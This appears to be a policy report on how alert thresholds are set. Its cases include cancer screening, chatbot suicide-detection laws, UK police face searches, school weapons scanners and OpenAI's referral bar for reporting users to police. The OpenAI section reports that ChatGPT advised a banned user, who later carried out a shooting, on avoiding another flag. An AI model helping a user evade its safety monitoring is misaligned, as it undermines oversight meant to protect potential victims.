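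The median participant would accept 2,250 extra false positives for one extra cancer found, and the middle half of answers ran from 1,250 to more than 4,250. Patients gave a median of 4,250 and professionals 1,250. Since 4,250 was the highest number on offer, the patients' real median could be higher. A quarter of participants preferred the enhanced scan at every number on offer. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the median was only 6. (That figure seems to apply the false-positive rate to all 5,000 people. Applying it to the 3,750 without polyps gives 4.5.)

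The researchers told patients that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel about once in 500 procedures. At that rate, 2,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would injure four or five people for each extra cancer found. Early detection also doesn't always lead to a cure. Some participants may have knowingly accepted this, but probably not all. Of the 47 who at first refused to trade at all, 16 changed their minds after a further reminder of the harms.

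Expert elicitation means putting such questions to professionals, who understand the procedures better. But the gap between the two groups in this study may not be due to expertise. All the patients were 55 or older and half the professionals were under 35, so the patients had more reason to fear bowel cancer themselves.

People find it easier to compare results than to state a cost ratio, meaning how many times worse one kind of error is than the other. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, showed ten adults pairs of cancer detectors, with the outcomes for 100 patients under each, and asked which they would want their doctor to use. A program used their answers to narrow down the threshold. The implied cost ratios ranged from about 1.8 to 31. For nine of the ten, the program's result correctly predicted at least 87% of their later choices,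 but none of the ten could state a ratio directly with full confidence.

The program stopped once it had narrowed each person's threshold to a band about three percentage points wide, so a ratio of 31 could be anything from roughly 20 to 63. The chatbot company's threshold is about 0.5%, so the same program would need a much finer scale, and people would have to compare outcomes for a million conversations instead of 100 patients.

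Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose between screening programmes, or no screening, for an unnamed cancer. They found that a false negative weighed about 11 times as much as a false positive. Participants saw deaths as a separate item, though, and a death weighed as much as roughly 100 to 200 false positives. (Both figures are rough because the published weight for a false positive has only one significant digit.)

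| Who answered | What the ratio compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 72 patients (Boone and colleagues) | Extra false positives accepted per extra bowel cancer found | Median 4,250, the highest on offer |
| 50 professionals (Boone and colleagues) | The same | Median 1,250 |
| Both groups (Boone and colleagues) | Extra false positives accepted per extra polyp found | Median 6 |
| 10 adults (Ali and colleagues) | Missed cancer and false alarm, in a general diagnosis | 1.8 to 31 |
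| 1,018 members of the public (Dennison and colleagues) | False negative and false positive, with deaths counted separately | About 11 |

Part of this spread arises because respondents answered different questions. In the bowel-scan survey, finding a cancer included the chance of saving a life, whereas in the UK survey a false negative meant only false reassurance and delay. An overseer who applied the UK survey's figure of 11 to missed cancers as a whole would set R far too low.

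The participants also disagreed with each other so much that an average describes few of them. About two-thirds of those in the UK survey focused on preventing deaths, and the model predicted that they would prefer screening even if it had only harms. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms. Two groups of patient and public representatives who helped design the survey recommended leaving the harms out entirely, but the researchers declined.

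The disagreement matters only if it changes the decision. If a new bowel scan caused 1,000 extra false positives per extra cancer found, the median patient and the median professional would both accept it. At 2,000, only the median patient would accept it, so someone would have to decide whose preference to follow.

The last method infers a cost ratio from past choices, as Vickers and colleagues did for the man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer. It is free and avoids hypothetical questions, but it assumes that somebody made the choice deliberately. If a hospital never changed Epic's recommended threshold, we can't infer how it weighs sepsis against interruptions. Fear of large fines can also shape a bank's choices, which then show how the bank views the fines. Past choices are better for checking a stated ratio. If a company says R is 200 but acts as if it were 20, someone should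 ask why.

All three surveys concern cancer, where the same person might suffer either error. A survey about violent threats would have to ask people to imagine both being attacked and having a stranger read an angry message they didn't mean. Most people might find the attack easier to picture, so the survey could overestimate R even if everyone answered honestly.

### Laws that require "evidence-based" detection

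Nearly a dozen US states have recently enacted laws that require companion chatbots to detect when users have suicidal thoughts and direct them to crisis services. Several of the laws require evidence-based detection methods. California's *CA SB243* requires them for "measuring suicidal ideation". According to Hanson's article *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, none of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

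The article reports that the Forum knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict whether someone intends self-harm or suicide, except in strictly clinical settings. Researchers disagree about which signals predict it best. One promising method sends people short surveys throughout the day, but it depends on honest and frequent answers. Language models respond well when users state an intention openly, but are inconsistent with vaguer remarks. In one test, a user mentioned having wondered about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

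The evidence from other sources is also limited. Earlier studies cited in *Evaluating LLMs for Suicide Risk Detection* had mixed results, and one tested models on invented psychiatric cases. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that methods for evaluating mental-health chatbots in real use are not yet good enough, partly because outcomes such as self-reported suicidal thoughts are hard to measure.

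Operators may still be able to follow the laws despite these findings. Predicting who intends to attempt suicide is harder than recognising that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts, and California's law, as worded, requires something closer to the second. Rarity may not be the main obstacle. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contained such thoughts, an operator could learn something useful about its misses by reviewing 3,000 unflagged conversations. It would first need a definition that different reviewers apply in the same way, and they are most likely to disagree about vague remarks.

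Most of the laws that require detection also require operators to report or publish totals, typically of how often they directed users to crisis services. These totals won't reveal the base rate because, as with confirmed alerts, a low number could mean few suicidal users or a poor detector. Hanson expects the reports to be inaccurate because detectors miss vague remarks. A regulator would learn more if operators also had to report their definition of a true case, the size of their sample from below the threshold and what they found in it.

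Privacy law makes that sample harder to collect. An operator that looks for missed cases must infer users' mental state from their conversations, and Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of inferred health data. Vermont requires consent that people can withdraw. If people at risk withhold consent more often than others, a random sample of those who consent will understate the misses, however large it is. Hanson suggests that lawmakers clarify safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they follow set rules. A safe harbour for small random samples with strict limits on access would let operators gather the evidence that the detection laws require.

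Until then, operators have to guess what will satisfy a state attorney general. In California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington, private individuals can also sue, so a court may have to decide, after someone has been harmed, what counts as evidence-based.

### Which party can supply which input

Whether base rates can be measured depends on how common true cases are. At Michigan Medicine, about 5% of the hospital stays that raised no alert involved sepsis, so a random sample of 1,000 such stays would have contained about 50 missed cases, enough for a useful estimate. A chatbot company can't do the same, even with millions of conversations, because the cases it looks for are much rarer.

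| Input | Common cases, such as sepsis | Rare cases, such as planned violence |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | The deployer | The developer, or a deployer with heavy traffic |
| Missed cases and base rate | The deployer, from a random sample | A developer with very heavy traffic, and only roughly |
| Cost of handling an alert | The deployer | The deployer |
| Harm from each kind of error | Surveys of patients, run by a public body | No established source, so an overseer has to set a range |

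The developer's claim to know the facts is strongest for rare cases, but even there it knows the detector's scores and error rates far better than the total number of misses. The deployer's claim is strongest for common cases and for the cost of handling alerts. An oversight function starts with almost none of these facts, but it can order developers and deployers to collect samples, pool the results from small deployers, and pay for surveys that no company has reason to run.

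Someone who did not collect the sample should check it. Vis describes a division that many banks use, in which the business runs the monitoring, a compliance department challenges it, and auditors check both. An overseer could divide the work in the same way for a chatbot company by choosing the random sample itself and having a second team review part of it.

### What to do when nobody knows

An organisation may have to set a threshold before anyone has good estimates of base rates or error costs. Turning the detector off until the evidence arrives is also a choice of threshold, and it misses every true case in the meantime. The organisation can instead set a provisional threshold and openly describe it as provisional.

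It should start by stating a range for each uncertain input. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a model that flags cell samples for expert review. It reports the model's net benefit at threshold probabilities from 5% to 30%, which correspond to cost ratios from about 19 down to 2.3. Readers can then see whether their own view of the costs would change the result. For the chatbot company, the band review gave 210 to 450 false alerts per extra catch, and the overseer limits R to between 50 and 250. Setting B is better unless the number of false alerts per extra catch is near 210 and R is near 250.

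A trial period should last long enough to answer a stated question. For the choice between A and B, the question is how many true cases lie between the two thresholds, which takes about 10 million conversations to answer. A developer with 100 million conversations a year could finish in about five weeks, but a customer with 20,000 a year would need 500 years, so its trial would have to use pooled data. The trial also can't be completely silent, because the company has to act if a reviewer finds someone who seems about to attack another person or attempt suicide, even if acting affects the experiment.

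An expiry date keeps a provisional value from becoming permanent through neglect. The value should expire early if the detector or the definition changes, since the trial's results would no longer apply. There also has to be a rule for what happens if the owner hasn't made a decision by the expiry date. It would be better to keep the detector running for a short fixed period while the overseer chooses the value, and to publish that the owner missed the deadline. Switching the detector off would leave people unprotected because of the owner's delay, and letting the old value continue indefinitely would make the expiry date meaningless.

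Legislators can apply the same idea to their own rules. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends that legislators require transparency to build up evidence and review the effects of chatbot laws after they pass. A state that required "evidence-based" detection now could set a date for that review, and by then it would have the operators' samples to examine.

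## What happens when the owner bears only one kind of error

When nobody has measured both kinds of error, whoever sets a threshold tends to rely on complaints. In autumn 2024, UK police chiefs raised the threshold of a national face-search system because it wrongly matched some groups of people far more often than others. They reversed the change within weeks, after forces complained about lost leads. The people the system wrongly matches can't complain, because they normally don't know that an officer has looked at their photograph.

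### The Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people the police have detained. Officers can search it with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera. Software from the company Cognitec lists the most similar faces that score above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An alert here is a search that returns at least one face, and a true case is a search for someone whose photograph is in the database.

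Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that a review by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had found the police's facial recognition system more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

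The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, gives slightly different dates. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a trade-press account of the inspectorate's November 2026 report, the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the setting later that month. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold was, so the setting may not have gone back to exactly its old value.

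The 2024 warning followed an earlier one in 2022, when Home Office tests found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups. The same tests found that an update to the software had increased correct matches sevenfold, which helps explain why forces valued it.

### Error rates by group

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The laboratory added a custody-style picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in this database and 3,914 with the volunteer's own picture left out, so any match had to be wrong.

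The table shows how often the software found the right person, and how often it returned a wrong match for someone who wasn't there.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
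| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate of wrong matches also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned wrong matches in 5.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% of searches for people over 41.

Wilding and Boffey report that wrong matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at certain settings, which fits the row for 0.80. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women probably comes from about one wrong match in 800 searches. But the gap is well established, as the laboratory found that the rate for white people as a whole was significantly lower than the rate for Asian and Black people.

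The trade-off between the two errors also differs by group, so a threshold that looks reasonable on average can work very badly for one group. Suppose police lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 and, for each group, run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who aren't. For white men, they would correctly identify about 5 more people and get about 16 more wrong matches. For Black women, they would correctly identify about one more person and get 286 more wrong matches, though the test is too small to measure a gain of one per 1,000 reliably.

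Raising the threshold still leaves some inequality. At 0.90 nobody was wrongly matched, but the software missed 17% of the Black men in the database and 1% of the Asian men. Police would miss more suspects in some groups than in others, and the victims of those suspects would be harmed.

A wrong match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search picture. The two usually belong to the same group. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong match if the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of these wrong matches but only about 1% of arrests. White men made up 29% of the wrong matches and 69% of arrests.

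The national database has about 100 times as many pictures as the test database, so each search has more chances to find a similar-looking stranger. The test pictures were also generally sharp and well posed, but CCTV images often aren't, so the right person will tend to score lower. At any given threshold, police can probably expect more wrong matches and fewer correct ones than the table shows.

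### What 56% and 14% leave out

Neither figure measures how many matches were correct. A search counts towards the 56% if the software lists anyone, even if the offender is not on the list. The table shows two invented sets of results that would both produce the council's figures.

| Per 100 searches | If most matches were wrong | If most matches were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: right person listed | 15 | 45 |
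| Lower threshold: only wrong people listed | 41 | 11 |
| Higher threshold: right person listed | 14 | 14 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people listed | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong matches avoided for each correct one lost | 41 | About 0.4 |

In the first case, the police lost one suspect per 100 searches under the higher threshold and avoided 41 useless results. In the second, they lost more than two-thirds of the suspects they could have identified. The forces' complaints are consistent with both cases, because officers would notice a sharp fall in results either way.

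Other evidence helps only a little. According to Biometric Update, the inspectorate found that the higher threshold reduced successful matches as well as false positives, so the change did have a downside. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that Police Scotland got 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches (about 2%). If English forces had a similar success rate, most of the 56% would have been wrong. But the Scottish figure covers two databases, one of them for child abuse images, so the comparison is weak.

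The council could have measured how often the higher threshold missed the right person. At 25,000 searches a month, the 42% that returned a match only at the lower threshold come to about 10,500. If investigators had followed up a random 500 of these, they could have estimated the share that listed the right person to within about four percentage points. Some of those cases would have stayed unsolved, so the council would also have needed pictures from solved cases where fingerprints or DNA had identified the suspect. Running these at both thresholds would have shown how many known offenders each threshold missed.

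To measure wrong matches, the council could have taken ordinary CCTV images of volunteers from each group who had never been arrested, and run them against the full database. It would then have needed to know how many wrong matches reviewing officers accepted, and what happened to the people concerned.

That evidence could have supported either threshold. The lower one would be justified if police found many more offenders with it and reliably dismissed wrong matches in every group, and the higher one if the extra matches from the lower threshold were nearly all wrong or led police to question innocent people. The council might also have found that the right threshold depended on the crime. Missing a murderer is far worse than missing a shoplifter, so a murder investigation could justify a lower threshold.

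### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office's main defence is that people, not the software, make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. If that review works, a wrong match takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, which is a good reason to accept many wrong matches.

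The Home Office also says that, at the setting police use, the software returned a match in over 99% of test searches for people who were in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. So the police were probably using a threshold at which at least one in ten test searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a wrong match.

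The inspectorate's findings make the human review look less dependable. Investigators didn't always look for corroborating evidence before acting. A match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. The respondents were 13% of eligible users, and the others may have been better or worse trained.

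Few forces checked the reviews properly. National rules require forces to audit 1% of their search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the council's figures for England and Wales. Two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none.

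Nobody knows how many people the wrong matches have harmed. In November 2025, the council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches. In December, the APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". POST says the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

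### What the regulator knew, and what changed in 2026

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The public found out when the Home Office published the test results on 4 December.

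An outside regulator therefore had no chance to challenge the reversal. The council heard from the forces that had lost leads but from no one representing the people in the database. Even a regulator without a veto could have asked how many of the lost matches were correct.

The Home Office responded by buying new software from Idemia that it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. By November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government expected to make the software available to police in 2027. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police are still using the old software at "biased settings".

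In the meantime, the Home Office and the council have relied on training and supervision. They told the ICO they were also adding oversight reports and equality assessments, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. These measures may reduce the harm from each wrong match, but they don't reduce the number of wrong matches.

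The larger change is a proposed law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, says the government will create an independent body to monitor police use of facial recognition and enforce standards. Biometric Update reports that this body could pause deployments, and that forces would have to use independent tests to show that their software isn't biased.

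The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, including that the council decide by the end of 2027 what data forces must collect on how well the searches work. Forces now make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but the inspectorate found they generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

### Thresholds for live cameras

Live cameras that scan passers-by have more openly stated thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64 for the NEC software that several forces use, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, and the Home Office has adopted that value. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its policy allows a lower value only if the application for a deployment gives "a full rationale". Suffolk's policy also lets the officer who authorises a deployment lower its threshold.

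This discretion can be sensible. If police are looking for someone who may be about to carry out an attack, a missed case is far worse than usual, and the expected-cost rule calls for a lower threshold. But the authorising officer belongs to the force that wants to find the suspect, and may not know the effect of a small change in the threshold. In a 2023 test of the NEC software, reported by Biometric Update, false positives rose at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and began to show a statistically significant imbalance between ethnic groups. The higher of these is only 0.06 below the recommended value. A good written rationale would therefore give both the reason for wanting more matches and the expected number of false alerts in each group.

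Essex Police said it would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even across groups. As Biometric Update explains, that figure came from tests of NEC's software, but Essex uses software from Corsight. Since August 2024, Essex has used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale. The laboratory later tested the Corsight software, and the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser reports no significant differences between groups at 55 or 63. Those results support the threshold of 55 on that measure, but Essex chose it before it had them.

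Essex reported only one false match in 383,000 scans, about as low a rate as the Metropolitan Police's. Forces seem to tolerate far fewer false alerts from live cameras than from searches of the national database. One possible reason is that a false live alert has consequences for the force itself, since it can lead officers to stop an innocent person in public, and that person may sue. A wrong match in a database search may be seen only by the operator. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, is taking the Metropolitan Police to court after live cameras misidentified him and officers, he says, detained him for 30 minutes.

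But a neutral body might also choose different standards for the two uses, because being stopped in the street is worse than having an officer glance at an old photograph, and very few passers-by are on a watchlist. So the difference in standards is consistent with the incentive argument but doesn't prove it.

### Weapons scanners in American schools

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which takes action against deceptive advertising, filed a complaint against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools. Customers can change a scanner's sensitivity, and raising it has the same effect as lowering an alert threshold.

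The FTC alleged that Evolv misled customers by claiming its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, the scanners missed knives in schools, including a seven-inch knife then used to stab a student in 2022. After the stabbing, the school raised the sensitivity setting, and the scanner produced many false alarms.

Evolv settled the case by agreeing not to make unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The case was about advertising, so it didn't establish which setting a school should use or who should choose it.

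The complaints an owner hears can change. Before an attack, a school with a weapons scanner hears about false alarms every morning from pupils in the queue and staff who have to search bags, but it hears nothing about the knives that get through. After a stabbing, the complaints are mostly about the missed knife. The school could then move from a threshold that is too high to one that is too low without learning anything new about how well the scanner works.

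Evolv had reasons to play down both errors. Frequent false alarms would make its scanners less attractive than ordinary metal detectors, and schools would not knowingly buy a scanner that missed knives. A buyer who believes a scanner makes few errors of either kind has no reason to ask how the setting trades one for the other.

Schools could measure this trade-off much more easily than police can. Staff could carry a range of knives through the scanner at each setting and count how many it detected. A few mornings of ordinary arrivals would give the false alarm rate. A school that did this before putting the scanner into regular use would know roughly how many missed knives and false alarms to expect at each setting, though it would still have to decide how many extra bag searches it would accept to find one more knife.

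### How much the incentive matters

An owner's incentives can distort a threshold only if they change which setting looks best. Suppose a police force loses 100 units when it fails to identify a suspect and 1 unit of staff time when it makes a wrong match, so its cost ratio is 100. If each wrong match also does an average of 4 units of harm to the person listed, the total loss per wrong match is 5 units and the ratio falls to 20.

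If most of the database's extra matches were wrong, as in the first column of the invented results, the lower threshold produced 41 wrong matches for each extra correct one. A force with a ratio of 100 would choose the lower threshold, but someone who counted all the harm would choose the higher one. If most of the extra matches were correct, both would choose the lower threshold, even though the force counts less of the harm. Because nobody published how many matches were correct, nobody outside the police can tell whether the reversal served only the forces or the public as well.

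The police can fairly reply that they answer for both errors. They face courts and inspectors when they arrest the wrong person, and victims and the press when they fail to find an offender. The harm from a missed offender also falls mainly on victims, so a force that thought only of its own workload might search too little. Schools face similar pressures, since parents can complain about searches and can sue over a stabbing. But these pressures depend on someone noticing the error. A wrong match that an operator dismisses, or that leads to a few discreet enquiries, may put no pressure on the force.

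An outside body could make the opposite mistake. For a regulator whose main task is to prevent bias, the safest choice in the laboratory's table is 0.90, the threshold at which nobody was wrongly matched. Moving from 0.85 to 0.90 would lose 55 correct matches per 1,000 searches for people in the database, and would avoid about 2 wrong matches per 1,000 searches for people who aren't. Few people would accept that trade unless suspects were hardly ever in the database. But the regulator would get little blame for offenders the police never found. New York's banking regulator similarly wrote a rule that barely mentions wrongly flagged customers.

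Overseers don't always favour caution, either. The inspectorate that now warns of wrongful arrests had earlier urged police to use these searches more. The bias test in the government's plan could also miss a problem if it checked only for statistically significant differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory did not find a statistically significant difference, although Black women had a wrong-match rate of 1.2% and white women had no wrong matches. With a database 100 times as large, that difference could matter. The regulator should therefore require a test large enough to detect the smallest gap it would consider unacceptable, and ask for the share of offenders missed at the same threshold.

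## OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

When a chatbot company decides whether to report a user to the police, other people bear most of the harm from a mistake. A needless report can send officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction, and people can die if the company fails to report a real threat. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It banned her ChatGPT account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then herself.

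### Three accounts of June 2025

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for a violation but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The automated threshold was low enough to catch this account, but the case stopped at human review, much as the June 2026 security alert did before the Hugging Face break-in.

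Van Rootselaar later opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users did not catch. OpenAI found it only after her name became public. According to Mother Jones, whose reporter reviewed parts of her chat history, she soon got advice from ChatGPT on avoiding another flag, then discussed firearms and imagined shootings for months. A lower referral threshold could not have helped with an account that OpenAI says it didn't know about. O'Leary promised to improve the system for catching returning users and to periodically reassess the automated detectors' thresholds.

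The Wall Street Journal reported on the June review from inside the company, and Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* repeat its account. The people suing OpenAI give a third version, which NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes along with the company's denials.

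| | OpenAI | Wall Street Journal report | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the review found | No credible and imminent planning | About a dozen employees read the messages. Some saw a possible real-world threat, others doubted that the case met the standard | The investigations team found a credible threat against real people |
| What staff wanted | Has denied that staff in these decisions neglect safety | Some wanted to tell the Canadian police | The team recommended telling the police |
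| Who decided | Not Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, and with no regard to public relations | Company leaders | Lehane's team overruled the investigators, and he and Sam Altman, the chief executive, approve referral decisions |

No court has tested the allegations in the last column. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, has since told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' summary of his evidence, *Southport Inquiry*.

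The disagreement matters because the fault lies in a different place depending on which account is right. Marc Miller, a Canadian minister, said that OpenAI "made an egregious human error" (CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*). But if OpenAI's account is right, its staff applied the standard as written, and any mistake was in the standard, which better training for reviewers would not have fixed. If the lawsuits are right, the reviewers judged the case well and someone with other priorities overruled them.

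### The old bar and the new one

OpenAI's written standard has hardly changed. In 2025, a reviewer could report a user who posed "an imminent threat to others", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. After the shooting, a spokeswoman described the threshold as "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* that it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

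OpenAI changed the evidence it accepts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers can judge the risk to be imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

The number of referrals seems to have changed far more than the wording of the standard. A second Wall Street Journal report put the usual figure at about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. OpenAI says it made more than 200 between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. Growth in ChatGPT's use could explain part of the rise, and the two figures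 may not count the same things. Even so, a reader comparing the two written standards would not have expected such a large change. When a standard relies on words like "credible", the people who apply it decide the actual threshold.

The phrase "credible and imminent" allows very different thresholds, as the expected-cost rule shows. If the phrase means more likely than not, OpenAI would be treating a missed attack as no worse than a needless police visit, which it surely doesn't believe. But suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, and the police could prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about. Then R is 200, and OpenAI should refer any user with more than about a 0.5% chance of carrying out an attack. OpenAI could defend a higher threshold by arguing that needless visits do more harm or that the police prevent fewer attacks than assumed here, and other people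 could check those claims.

On these invented numbers, the increase in referrals is easy to justify. The old practice would have produced at most about 8 referrals a quarter, so more than 190 of the recent ones are extra. At R = 200, the extra referrals would be worthwhile on average if they included a single preventable attack, although the weakest might still not be worth making.

OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the attack. If the new criteria applied by the time of the shooting, OpenAI could have used them to reread the cases it had recently closed under the old ones. It would have needed to reread only the cases in which staff had argued about calling the police, not every banned account. Anyone who lowers a threshold for referring people to the police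 should probably do this routinely, because some of the people who weren't referred under the old threshold may still be planning something.

### Ten cases and a school in Texas

OpenAI has not published error rates for either threshold. The best public description of how staff compared cases comes from Mint's retelling of the second Journal report. In the summer of 2025, employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to review about ten cases and agree on criteria. The investigators wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly in line with Altman's view.

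In one of the cases, OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. Another involved a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school and had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

As Mint describes it, the evidence in Texas looks at least as strong as several days of gun-violence scenarios from Van Rootselaar. The Texas user, whose messages seemed more alarming, has hurt nobody as far as anyone knows. But a user with a 5% chance of attacking a school will usually not do it, and almost everyone would want the police to hear about a 5% chance. The lack of a known attack therefore doesn't show that the decision in Texas was right or that the messages were useless as a warning.

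Reviewing ten cases can help staff write criteria, because they have to explain why they would report one user and not another, but ten cases are too few to show how often a threshold fails. Even if OpenAI had reported none of the ten users and none had attacked anyone, the true rate of attacks among such users could be as high as 26%.

### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI announced the figure of more than 200 referrals on 30 October 2026 and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from. HeadTopics says they concerned credible and imminent attack planning, but one of the two examples OpenAI linked to was a cyberstalking case in Florida, so it isn't clear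 what the count includes.

The other example was a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so his case can't be one of the 200.

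His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. This complaint deserves an answer whether or not he is guilty, because an outsider can't tell a violent plan from a story that the chatbot encouraged without reading both sides of the conversation.

The case also shows why it is hard to judge whether a referral was correct. There was no murder, either because the arrest prevented one or because the farmer never meant to kill his son. To tell a prevented attack from a false alert, someone would have to look at what the police found, such as a weapon, a purchase or a message to somebody else.

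OpenAI publishes far more about requests from the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for data other than content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. For the previous half-year, OpenAI also reported the results, including that it disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests. The same page lists 126,597 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. Since OpenAI counts these reports, it can presumably count its own referrals to the police too.

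OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the report will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to any particular figures. The table below lists the figures an outsider would need to judge the threshold.

| Figure for each half-year | What an outsider could judge with it |
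|---|---|
| Users and conversations scanned, by country | Whether growth explains a rise in referrals |
| Accounts flagged, reviewed, escalated, banned for violence and referred | At which stage most cases drop out |
| Referrals by type, such as a named victim, a general plan or stalking | Whether two periods count the same thing |
| What the police did and what they found | Roughly how many referrals were true cases |
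| Accounts that staff escalated but did not refer, with any violence that later came to light | What the referral bar misses |
| Results of a random sample of conversations that raised no alert | What the automated threshold misses |
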